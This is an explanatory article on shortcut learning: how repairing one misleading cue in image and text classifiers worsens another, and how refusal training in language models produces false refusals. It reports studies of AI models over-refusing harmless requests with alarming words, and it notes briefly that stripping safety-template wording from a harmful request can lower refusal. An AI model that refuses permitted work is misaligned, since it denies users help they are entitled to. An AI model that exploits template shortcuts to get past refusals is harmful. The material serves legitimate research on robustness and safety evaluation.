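# Whac-a-mole effects: how removing one shortcut can strengthen others, in classifiers and in refusal training

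## Shortcuts, false refusals and the side effects of repairing them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because of an incidental correlation and fails when that correlation is gone. In the usual example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can score well by responding to the water instead of the bird. It will then mislabel a duck standing in a field. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects similar cases from medicine, where diagnostic models depended on hospital identifiers, and from manufacturing, where a model of sheet-metal quality depended on production speed instead of the forces on the metal.

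A mitigation is any change to data, training or inference meant to make a model ignore a misleading feature. Mitigations have side effects. For example, a model that no longer responds to the background may do worse than before on pictures where another feature is misleading. Researchers call this the whac-a-mole effect, after the arcade game in which another mole pops up as soon as the player hits one.

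Large language models have a related problem. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and the models end up refusing some harmless ones too, often those that share words with harmful requests. Researchers call this false refusal or over-refusal. Attempts to repair it can also go wrong, because the model may start to answer harmful requests or keep refusing harmless ones that are worded differently. How far this is the same problem as shortcuts in classifiers is still partly an open question. Experimenters can build a classifier's training data themselves, so they know exactly which features mislead it. To study refusal, they often have to use finished models whose developers have not published the training data, so the evidence is weaker.

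### How a classifier learns a shortcut

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe a neural network they trained at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to score comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. They trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

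The explanation is how often each word appeared in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, while "atheist" was about as common in toxic comments as overall. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of all the comments was toxic, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 9% of the rest.

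Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in the direction that would have lowered the error. When a toxic comment contains both an insult and the word "gay", the adjustment strengthens the link from each to a high toxicity score, because either link would have lowered the error. Only non-toxic comments containing "gay" weaken that word's link, and the data held few of them. Without enough of these counterexamples, according to Dixon and colleagues, the network gets no error signal that would force it to distinguish toxic from non-toxic uses of the word.

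The core feature is the part of the input that determines the right answer, here the hostility of the comment. The cue is the feature that a shortcut uses, here the identity term. These roles depend on the task. If the job were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird the cue. The survey also gives reasons why networks often rely on the cue even when the core feature is available: the cue may be easier to learn, the core feature may be noisier, and very large networks can memorise the few training examples for which the cue gives the wrong answer.

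### Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and reliance

The comments fall into four groups when sorted by label and cue. The group sizes below follow from the shares that Dixon and colleagues published, but the accuracies are invented for illustration.

| True label | Contains "gay" | The cue points to | Comments per 100,000 | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | yes | toxic (right) | 288 | 95% |
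| Toxic | no | non-toxic (wrong) | 9,312 | 80% |
| Non-toxic | yes | toxic (wrong) | 212 | 40% |
| Non-toxic | no | non-toxic (right) | 90,188 | 98% |

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data with the same correlations as the training data, and for this classifier it is 96.2%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the groups. Here it is 40%, because the classifier labels most harmless comments that mention gay people as toxic. This group has only 212 comments, so even if the classifier got all of them wrong, in-distribution accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

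Gaps in real experiments can be even larger. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network to tell cats from dogs after adding a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating to the photographs as artificial cues. Each cue agreed with the right answer 95% of the time. The network reached 99.2% accuracy in distribution and 0.0% in the worst of the sixteen groups formed by the four cues.

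Accuracy in a group is a different quantity from reliance, which is how much a model's output changes when a cue changes and the core feature does not. Measuring reliance takes an intervention. Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences, such as one in which a speaker states an identity and invites questions, and slotted different identity terms into the same sentence. Any difference in score between two versions then comes from the term alone. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, use a related measure that they call robust error:

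$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{s'} \ell(y, M(z, s'))\big]$$

In this formula, *z* stands for the core features of an input, *y* for the right answer, *M* for the model and *ℓ* for the size of its error. The formula sets the cue *s′* to the value that gives the largest error for each input, then averages over inputs. If a model ignores the cue, its robust error equals its ordinary error, so a gap between the two is a sign that the model relies on the cue.

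### How refusal training works

A language model that has learned to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. To prevent this, developers assemble harmful requests and pair each with a refusal, then assemble harmless requests and pair each with a helpful answer. Further training makes the paired response more probable in both cases. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

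$$\alpha \cdot (\text{error on harmful requests}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{error on harmless requests})$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring robust refusal over preserving the model's general usefulness. Many developers add a further stage that rewards preferred responses over worse ones.

The terms from the toxicity example carry over fairly well. The label is now "refuse" or "answer", the core feature is what the request would help someone do, and the cue is its wording. A false refusal occurs when the model refuses a harmless request, most often one with alarming words. Harmful compliance is the opposite error, in which the model answers a request it should have refused.

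Verbs such as "kill", "destroy" and "attack" occur mostly in harmful requests in the training data, so they appear mostly alongside refusals. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) argues that the model learns to map the word to the refusal and ignores the context. The effect can also spread beyond single words. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers tracked the probability of refusal while training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that it reached about 10% even for ordinary requests in the early and middle phases. They explain that a training step on one request also changes the model's response to other requests, and that the change is larger when the model processes the two requests more similarly. Refusals learned on harmful requests therefore spread to harmless ones that resemble them.

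Ordinary phrases can also become cues for refusal. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless material in harmful training requests, including phrases like "Can you help me". *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that refusal in reasoning models had also become tied to the prompt templates common in safety training data. This shortcut can cause false refusals, and it also lets an attacker make refusal less likely by removing the template from a harmful request.

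### Testing for false refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set for this failure, and later sets follow a similar pattern. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, a request to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program, is safe. Its unsafe contrast is worded as similarly as possible but is about killing a person. Other types cover figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions of alarming terms, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

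The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Two 2023 models, both long since superseded, failed in opposite ways. Mistral AI's 7B model, running without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but also only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, but also 38% of the safe ones.

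Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. They suspect that words like "killing" rarely had a safe sense in Llama 2's safety training, but could not check because Meta had not published the data. They also warn that, although failing on a type of prompt demonstrates a weakness, passing on 25 short English questions does not show that the weakness is absent elsewhere. This warning matters more after a repair, which may have fixed how the model responds to the test's vocabulary and little else.

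Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) later tested reliance on words more directly in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that kept the meaning and had no association with harm. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing an inert word changed refusal by at most 2 points, so rewording itself is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers used a search procedure to find an influential word in each prompt, so the range applies to sensitive words in prompts that already drew refusals, not to words in general. The experiment also doesn't establish where the sensitivity came from, because it used finished models and did not vary their training data, as the classifier studies can.

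### What can follow a repair

Suppose a developer has mitigated one cue, for instance by adding harmless training examples that contain the word in question. Four unwanted things can follow, alone or together:

- Reliance moves to another cue, so that the model's output depends on that cue more than it did before.
- A group loses accuracy although reliance on no cue has risen, because the mitigated cue had been helping the model with that group.
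- Ordinary in-distribution accuracy falls, because the cue did carry information about the right answer in data like the training data.
- The model refuses less of everything, harmful requests included.

Removing one shortcut can lower a classifier's accuracy even if its reliance on the others doesn't rise. An image classifier might, for example, add up 3 votes from the core feature, 2 from the background and 4 from a watermark, each counting for or against the right answer. When the background favours the right answer and the watermark favours the wrong one, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the classifier is correct. If mitigation removes the background's votes, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the classifier is wrong, although the watermark still has 4 votes. Alavi, who analyses a linear model with this additive structure, calls the mechanism "loss of accidental support".

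Papers often use one name for several of these outcomes. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, which documented the effect in 2023 on image benchmarks such as UrbanCars, defines it as a case where mitigating one shortcut "amplifies reliance on others". Alavi uses the same name for loss of accidental support. UrbanCars measures accuracy gaps between groups, and as Alavi points out, such a gap can widen because the model has lost a helpful cue. Showing that reliance has risen therefore requires changing the other cue and comparing the model's response before and after the repair. Here, the whac-a-mole effect means that after mitigation of one cue, the model does worse than before where another cue misleads. Amplification is the narrower case in which reliance on the other cue has risen.

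A lower rate of false refusals is similarly ambiguous. The model may be separating harmful from harmless requests more cleanly, or it may have a higher threshold for refusing anything, in which case it also complies with more harmful requests. Only tests on harmful requests can distinguish these explanations, and a summary score can hide the difference again. Xue and colleagues report both error rates but also average them into one figure for overall comparison. With invented numbers, if false refusals fell from 50% to 20% while harmful compliance rose from 2% to 10%, the average would improve from 26% to 15%, even though the model would be answering five times as many harmful requests.

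## Experiments in which fixing one cue worsened another

To test whether reducing a model's reliance on one cue makes it perform worse when another cue is misleading, researchers need training images with at least two known cues and a separate test for each. Most earlier benchmarks had one cue. Waterbirds, the most widely used, tests only the background. Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues at Meta AI and the University of Rochester therefore built two datasets for *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*. They inserted both cues themselves in the first, UrbanCars. The second is a test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Those photographs already contained the cues.

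### UrbanCars and its three gaps

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The classifier decides whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a pickup truck or van. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes include forest and field roads. The urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

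In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time. They vary independently, so multiplying the probabilities gives the group sizes. The accuracies in the last column follow from the figures that Li and colleagues report for standard training of a ResNet-50, a common image network.

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Images out of 8,000 | Accuracy |
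|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 7,220 | 99.2% |
| misleads | matches | 4.75% | 380 | 82.3% |
| matches | misleads | 4.75% | 380 | 86.4% |
| misleads | misleads | 0.25% | 20 | 28.4% |

In the validation and test sets each cue matches only half the time, so every group is the same size. To get in-distribution accuracy, the researchers weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives 97.6%. They then subtract this number from the accuracy of each group in which something misleads:

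- The background gap is the accuracy where only the background misleads, minus in-distribution accuracy: 82.3 − 97.6 = −15.3 points.
- The object gap is the same difference where only the object misleads, −11.2 points.
- The combined gap covers images in which both mislead, and it is −69.2 points.

A gap of zero means that the misleading cue does not reduce the classifier's accuracy. When both cues are misleading, the network classifies 28.4% of images correctly, which is worse than guessing between two types. The researchers used three gaps instead of the usual worst-group accuracy, which would reflect only the last row of the table.

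### Repairs that use labels for one cue

A developer may notice that backgrounds mislead a model and label the background of every training image, but miss that objects in the images also mislead it. Li and colleagues consider such incomplete labels typical of real datasets. They simulated this with four existing repair methods, giving each method first only the background labels and then only the object labels.

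Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) sorts the training images into groups by car type and labelled cue, then concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Domain-independent training gives each value of the labelled cue its own final classifier on top of a shared network. Last-layer retraining takes a network trained the standard way and retrains only its final layer on a subsampled set.

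| Labelled cue | Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| | Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| | Domain-independent | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| | Subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Standard | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
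| | Group DRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| | Domain-independent | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| | Subsampling | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Standard training uses no cue labels. Its figures still differ slightly between the two halves because the researchers stopped each run at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images, which they computed only from the available labels.

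All eight repairs narrowed the gap for the labelled cue and widened the gap for the other one. With labels for both cues, the same four methods narrowed all three gaps, so the widening comes from the missing labels rather than from the methods themselves.

Subsampling with object labels widened the background gap the most, from −15.4 to −60.2. Accuracy on images with only a misleading background fell from 82.2% to 32.9%. The method keeps about 800 of the 8,000 training images, 200 for each combination of car type and object. In this subset, the object does not predict the car type, but the background still matches the car type 95% of the time.

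Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this. The combined gap narrowed in all eight cases, and under subsampling with object labels, accuracy on images with two misleading cues rose from 28.8% to 30.7%. A developer who tracked only that number would have seen a small improvement, although accuracy had fallen 49 points on a group 19 times as common in the training data.

Last-layer retraining widened the gap for the unlabelled cue least, by 2.3 points with background labels and 3.7 with object labels. It also did the least to correct reliance on the labelled cue. Li and colleagues call it the more conservative strategy for datasets that may contain unlabelled cues.

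*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports a related test on synthetic images with one labelled cue, a style taken from either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and one unlabelled cue, colour. It compares ways of retraining the last layer that depend on the labels to different degrees. The less a method depended on the labels, the more robust the network became to both cues, and this advantage grew as colour became more strongly correlated with the right answer. The test measured worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether any retraining method made the network worse on colour than standard training did.

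### Repairs that infer the cue from early mistakes

Some methods try to avoid the work of labelling cues. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the training images the first got wrong (100 times the normal weight in the UrbanCars experiments). This assumes that a barely trained network has learned only the easiest cue, so its mistakes should be the images in which that cue misleads. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts from a barely trained network, but uses the network's behaviour to sort the images into groups and then applies Group DRO to them.

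Both methods assume that there is one easy cue to find. Li and colleagues checked which feature a network relies on during standard training. After each epoch, they compared its answers on the validation images with the type of car, the background and the object. These three features vary independently in those images, so the answers of a network that doesn't use a feature will match it about half the time. After the first epoch, the answers matched the background on 82.6% of images, the object on 60.6% and the car on 55.2%. After the second epoch, agreement with the background had fallen to about 71%, while agreement with the object had risen to about 71% and agreement with the car to 63.4%.

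The network therefore learns the background first and the object slightly later, and the choice of when to stop the first network decides which cue gets worse:

| Method | Epochs for the first network | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 |

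The explanation fits the first epoch well. A network that mostly follows the background makes most of its mistakes on images with unusual backgrounds, so the second round of training emphasises those images. The explanation fits the second epoch less well. By then the network agrees with both cues equally often, so one might expect its mistakes to include both images with unusual backgrounds and images with unusual objects. Yet both methods reduced reliance on the object and increased reliance on the background. The researchers say the second epoch makes the object's labels easier to infer, which describes the outcome but doesn't explain why it favours the object.

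Training JTT's first network for much longer doesn't solve the problem either. JTT's developers trained it for 40 to 60 epochs on Waterbirds. With those settings on UrbanCars, both gaps stayed within about half a point of standard training, probably because a network trained for that long misclassifies few training images, which leaves JTT few to upweight. Learning from Failure, a method that assumes a network learns the misleading cue first, narrowed the background gap to −11.6 but widened the object gap to −18.4.

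Training changes that aren't meant to remove a cue can also have this effect. CutMix, a common technique for improving accuracy, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. On UrbanCars it narrowed the object gap from −11.2 to −4.8 but widened the background gap from −15.3 to −45.0. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that labelling by area is the cause, because when the background takes up more of an image than the object, the mixed label rewards the network for predicting from the background.

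### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

UrbanCars images are collages, so they don't show whether the effect appears with cues that nobody planted. In ImageNet, the researchers noticed that many training photographs in the "carton" category have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 classifies 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% across all categories.

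"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" introduced ImageNet-W, a test set made by laying a translucent watermark over every ImageNet validation photograph. The watermark cut ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network labelled goldfish and hens as cartons. Its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points. The paper calls this rise the carton gap, and a smaller gap indicates less reliance on the watermark. The researchers chose the watermark's wording partly because it had the largest effect of those they tried. A watermark with the English word "shortcut" raised carton accuracy by only 8 points, so ImageNet-W is close to a worst case.

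They measured two other cues with existing test sets. For texture, they used the drop in accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep the shapes of the photographs but take their textures from paintings. For background, they used the drop in accuracy when each object appears on a background from a random category instead of its own. The table shows the results of repairs that each targeted one cue. For all these results, including the standard figures, the researchers retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50.

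| Training images | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| With random watermarks added | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| With style transfer (random textures) | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| With swapped backgrounds | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each repair helped with the cue it targeted, but style transfer and background swapping both increased the carton gap because they tend to preserve the watermark. Style transfer keeps shapes, so the watermark often stays legible and sometimes stands out more than in the original photograph. Swapping the background doesn't remove the watermark, which lies over the carton.

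The changes were larger in a ResNet-50 trained entirely on stylised images. The texture gap almost vanished, at −4.3, but the carton gap rose from +40 to +52 and ordinary accuracy fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. However, the overall accuracy lost to the watermark fell from 26.6 to 17.3 points, so the two measures of reliance on the watermark, this loss and the carton gap, moved in opposite directions.

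### Models with larger training sets

Li and colleagues tested whether training on far more images than ImageNet contains avoids the problem, by comparing several of the largest vision models with networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet. One was SWAG, which Meta first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With a new final classifier, a mid-sized SWAG model lost far less accuracy than the comparison network on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects (19.8 points against 50.4), but its background gap was almost twice as large (−10.4 against −5.4). After further training of the whole model on ImageNet, its background gap was −4.4, better than the comparison network's.

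SEER, which was trained on a billion Instagram images, roughly halved the loss of accuracy from the watermark and reduced the carton gap from +32 to +18, but did slightly worse on backgrounds (−7.1 against −6.4). The large version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, did at least as well as the comparison network on all five measures but still had a carton gap of +12. Watermarked photographs of cartons also appear in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web images that others have used to train CLIP models.

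These comparisons are weaker evidence than the repair experiments. The models differ in training data and method, and nobody trained SWAG or SEER to ignore a particular cue. The results show that a model can be better on one cue and worse on another, but not that the first difference caused the second. The models are also several years old.

### Noise in the measurements

Li and colleagues ran each UrbanCars experiment six times with different random seeds and published the averages without error bars. They report a test set of 500 images, but *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports 1,000. With 500, each gap would be measured on 125 images, so a single image would change it by 0.8 points in any one run. Li and colleagues also report two different values for the same JTT combined gap, −40.1 and −37.6.

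The gaps doubled or quadrupled with Group DRO, domain-independent training and subsampling, which is well outside this range. The change from −11.2 to −13.3 for JTT with one epoch is not well outside it.

The ImageNet evidence is much weaker. In their main comparison of repairs, the researchers marked 28 figures as worse than standard training and gave the ratio for each. For 19 of them the ratio is between 1.01 and 1.09, and the paper describes no repeated runs for ImageNet. Six of the nine larger ratios concern the carton gap. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so each carton photograph counts for two points, and the rise from +30 to +36 after style transfer is a difference of three photographs. Ordinary retraining of the last layer, without any repair, had already moved the carton gap by ten points, from +40 to +30. The preserved watermarks make the style-transfer result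 plausible, but a difference of three photographs is too small to establish it.

For the methods that work without labels, the researchers chose when to stop training by accuracy on validation images, using labels for both cues. A developer who doesn't know about the second cue couldn't do this, so the published gaps for those methods may be better than one would get in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs under harsher conditions, with little data and with validation sets that had the same misleading correlations as the training sets. They found that choosing between models was unreliable because there were so few images from the rare groups. Each of their datasets had only one misleading feature, so they could not test whether a repair made another one worse.

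### Repeating the experiment, and measuring reliance directly

Alavi reran UrbanCars in 2026 with the same network design, running each method three times and reporting standard deviations. Standard training gave a background gap of −8.3 ± 0.5 and an object gap of −10.1 ± 0.3. JTT with a one-epoch first network nearly closed the background gap (−1.2 ± 3.3) but widened the object gap to −16.4 ± 4.7. This agrees in direction with the 2023 result, although the variation between runs is large relative to the 6.3-point change in the object gap. The background gap under standard training was about half its 2023 size, so gap sizes depend a good deal on training details. Alavi ran Group DRO only with labels for both cues, so the rerun doesn't test the one-label repairs that had the largest side effects.

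The rerun also includes a direct measurement of reliance, which is missing from the 2023 study of UrbanCars. Because each UrbanCars image consists of separate layers, a researcher can replace one layer and leave everything else exactly as it was, and the same technique appears in *Inference Dynamics*. Alavi swapped the object for one of the opposite type and counted how often the network's answer changed:

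| Training | Accuracy where only the object misleads | Answers changed by swapping the object | Answers changed by swapping the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4% | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| JTT | 75.8% | 13.7% | 14.6% |

After JTT, the network did 12.6 points worse where the object was misleading, yet swapping the object changed its answer less often. This is a whac-a-mole effect with no sign of amplification, although Alavi describes it as one repair amplifying the other shortcut. Part of the 12.6-point loss reflects a general decline, since in-distribution accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. Counting changed answers is also a coarse measure of reliance, because a cue can gain influence on the network's score without changing the answer more often.

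Li and colleagues published no such counts for the repairs that used labels for one cue, so their UrbanCars results establish a large whac-a-mole effect but not amplification. The carton gap on ImageNet comes closer to measuring reliance because it compares the same photographs with and without a watermark, but the numbers there are the smallest.

A second experiment by Alavi gives a cleaner demonstration, using photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a translucent watermark matched it 90% of the time. Alavi trained ResNet-50 networks on images in which one cue varied at random, and ran each version five times. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9%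 to 86.2%. These losses are much smaller than those on UrbanCars, but they are at least ten times the variation between runs.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with a random background and to 85.8% with a random watermark. In a CLIP model, the average changes went in the same directions whether Alavi retrained the whole model or only the last layer. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and this CLIP model from 2021, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in current vision models.

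## Text classifiers: bias that survives or moves to other words

Any word or pair of words might mislead a text classifier, whereas for an image classifier a developer can list a few candidates, such as the background, a watermark or a nearby object. Researchers have studied shortcuts in text mostly through natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, 2,368 training examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not.

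A single word doesn't determine whether two sentences agree. But according to *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (Zhou and Bansal, 2020), the crowdworkers who wrote natural language inference (NLI) examples were likely to use negation words when they needed a contradiction, and to keep most of the premise's words when they needed an entailment.

After a repair, a classifier may still rely on the targeted cue, rely more on a different one, or both. Several well-known results can't show which happened, often because the researchers measured the training data or the classifier's internal state instead of its answers.

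### The cue remained

An obvious fix is to add counterexamples. Zhou and Bansal took inference examples that go against the pattern, such as pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions, and added between 500 and 50,000 copies of them to the training set. They also wrote artificial counterexamples by appending an empty phrase like "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Both methods reduced the bias slightly, but even large amounts of added data did not remove it. Developers also have to know each cue in advance. For instance, the models tended to predict "neutral" when the word "also" appeared, and correcting every such word by hand is impractical.

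Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, automated the correction for thousands of words at once. They gave each training example a weight, which sets how much the example counts during training, and chose the weights so that no word would predict any label. For every word and every label, they aimed for

$$\frac{\text{total weight of examples with the word and the label}}{\text{total weight of examples with the word}} = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

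To give each of the three labels a third of the weight for "nobody", the 13 examples that aren't contradictions would have to carry two thirds of it, so each would count about 364 times as much as a typical contradiction. SNLI has 3,866 words that appear at least 100 times and occur with every label, and no set of weights is likely to balance them all exactly. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to minimise the total squared deviation. This reduced the average imbalance per word in three datasets. In a fourth, MNLI, the average imbalance was already low and rose from 0.022 to 0.084, so they dropped that dataset from the later experiments.

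They then trained new classifiers on the reweighted data and tested them with the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. For contradiction in SNLI, these included "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat". The tests compared accuracy on examples with the usual label for such a word and examples with an unusual one. A classifier that ignores the words should be about equally accurate on both. The p-value in the table is the probability of getting accuracy at least as high as observed on the usual examples by chance alone, so a tiny value is strong evidence of bias. Each range covers three runs of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019.

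| Dataset | Imbalance per word, original weights | Imbalance per word, new weights | p-values, original weights | p-values, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 0.057 | 0.040 | 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI (inference) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |

On SNLI and QQP the bias clearly survived. On QNLI the evidence of bias was weak before the repair and disappeared after it. The p-values don't show how much bias survived, because a small difference in accuracy can produce a tiny p-value when the test set is large.

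RoBERTa might have brought the bias from its earlier training on general text. To check, Serrano and colleagues trained two smaller networks from scratch for each dataset, one with the original weights and one with the new weights. All six networks showed strong evidence of bias. On QQP the p-value fell after reweighting, from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶², although the paper says p-values rose throughout. With only one run for each set of weights, this is weak evidence that reweighting made the bias worse.

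The researchers offer two explanations that concern the examples themselves. First, extra weight doesn't add variety, so a network trained on 13 heavily weighted sentences still gets only 13 examples of how "nobody" can occur without a contradiction. Second, unusual examples may be of lower quality. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show what anyone's favourite thing is, so a hypothesis with the word "favorite" is nearly always neutral, and the exceptions may be odd. Odd examples would also lower a classifier's accuracy on the unusual set even if the classifier ignored the word, so the test is only indirect evidence that a classifier relies on the word.

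In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected that training on examples written by a language model would strengthen the overlap cue, the tendency to predict entailment when the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MNLI, then on up to 73,080 generated examples, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make word overlap and similar cues misleading. They tried six starting points, which differed in how much human-written data the model had seen. Only one showed the expected pattern of lower accuracy on HANS and higher accuracy on MNLI.

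Their counts may explain this. Pairs with complete overlap were more than twice as common among the generated entailments as among the human-written ones, but overlap was barely more correlated with the label. About 92% of overlapping pairs were entailments in the generated data, compared with 90% in the original. When the researchers selected generated data in which every entailment had complete overlap and no other example did, accuracy on misleading HANS pairs fell towards zero.

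### Another cue gained

To test whether a repair increases reliance on a second cue, researchers have to know what that cue is. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two cues in each of six small tasks and targeted only one for repair. In one task, the classifier decides whether two sentences that differ in a single word use synonyms, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". The targeted cue was a single word. The researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some of the synonym pairs and with "love" in some of the antonym pairs. The hidden cue was overlap between the sentences, which they created by adding an opening phrase, "What we think" or "What we believe", that matched across the two sentences for synonyms and differed for antonyms.

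They applied three repairs to BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Each starts from an estimate, *p*, of how strongly the targeted cue alone points to the right label. When the cue is absent, *p* is 0.5.

- Reweighting gives each example a weight proportional to 1 − *p*, so an example that the cue predicts with 90% confidence counts a fifth as much as one without the cue.
- Product of experts multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the cue's during training. If the cue already gives the right answer, the combined error is small and the classifier learns little from that example.
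- Confidence regularisation trains a new classifier to imitate the old one, with less certain targets wherever the cue is strong. If the old classifier was 99% sure and *p* is 0.9, the new target is about 61%.

The researchers measured reliance by how often the classifier's answer matched the label that a cue pointed to. As in the UrbanCars validation images, the two cues and the core feature vary independently in the test data:

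$$P(\text{answer} \mid c_2) = \sum_{t}\sum_{c_1} P(\text{answer} \mid c_1, c_2, t)\, P(c_1)\, P(t)$$

*c₂* is the hidden cue, *c₁* the targeted cue and *t* the core feature. The formula holds the hidden cue fixed and averages over everything else. A value of 0.5 means the hidden cue has no influence, and 1 means the answer always follows it.

Reweighting and product of experts worked almost perfectly on the targeted cue. Reliance on it fell from between 0.85 and 0.99 to about 0.5 in all six tasks. The table shows the results for the hidden cue, averaged over five runs.

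| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
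| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

Reliance on the hidden cue rose in 15 of the 18 cases, although the paper says it rose "consistently". The three exceptions were all under confidence regularisation, where reliance rose in three tasks and fell in the other three. That method also removed less of the targeted cue, leaving reliance on it at 0.68 in the pronoun task.

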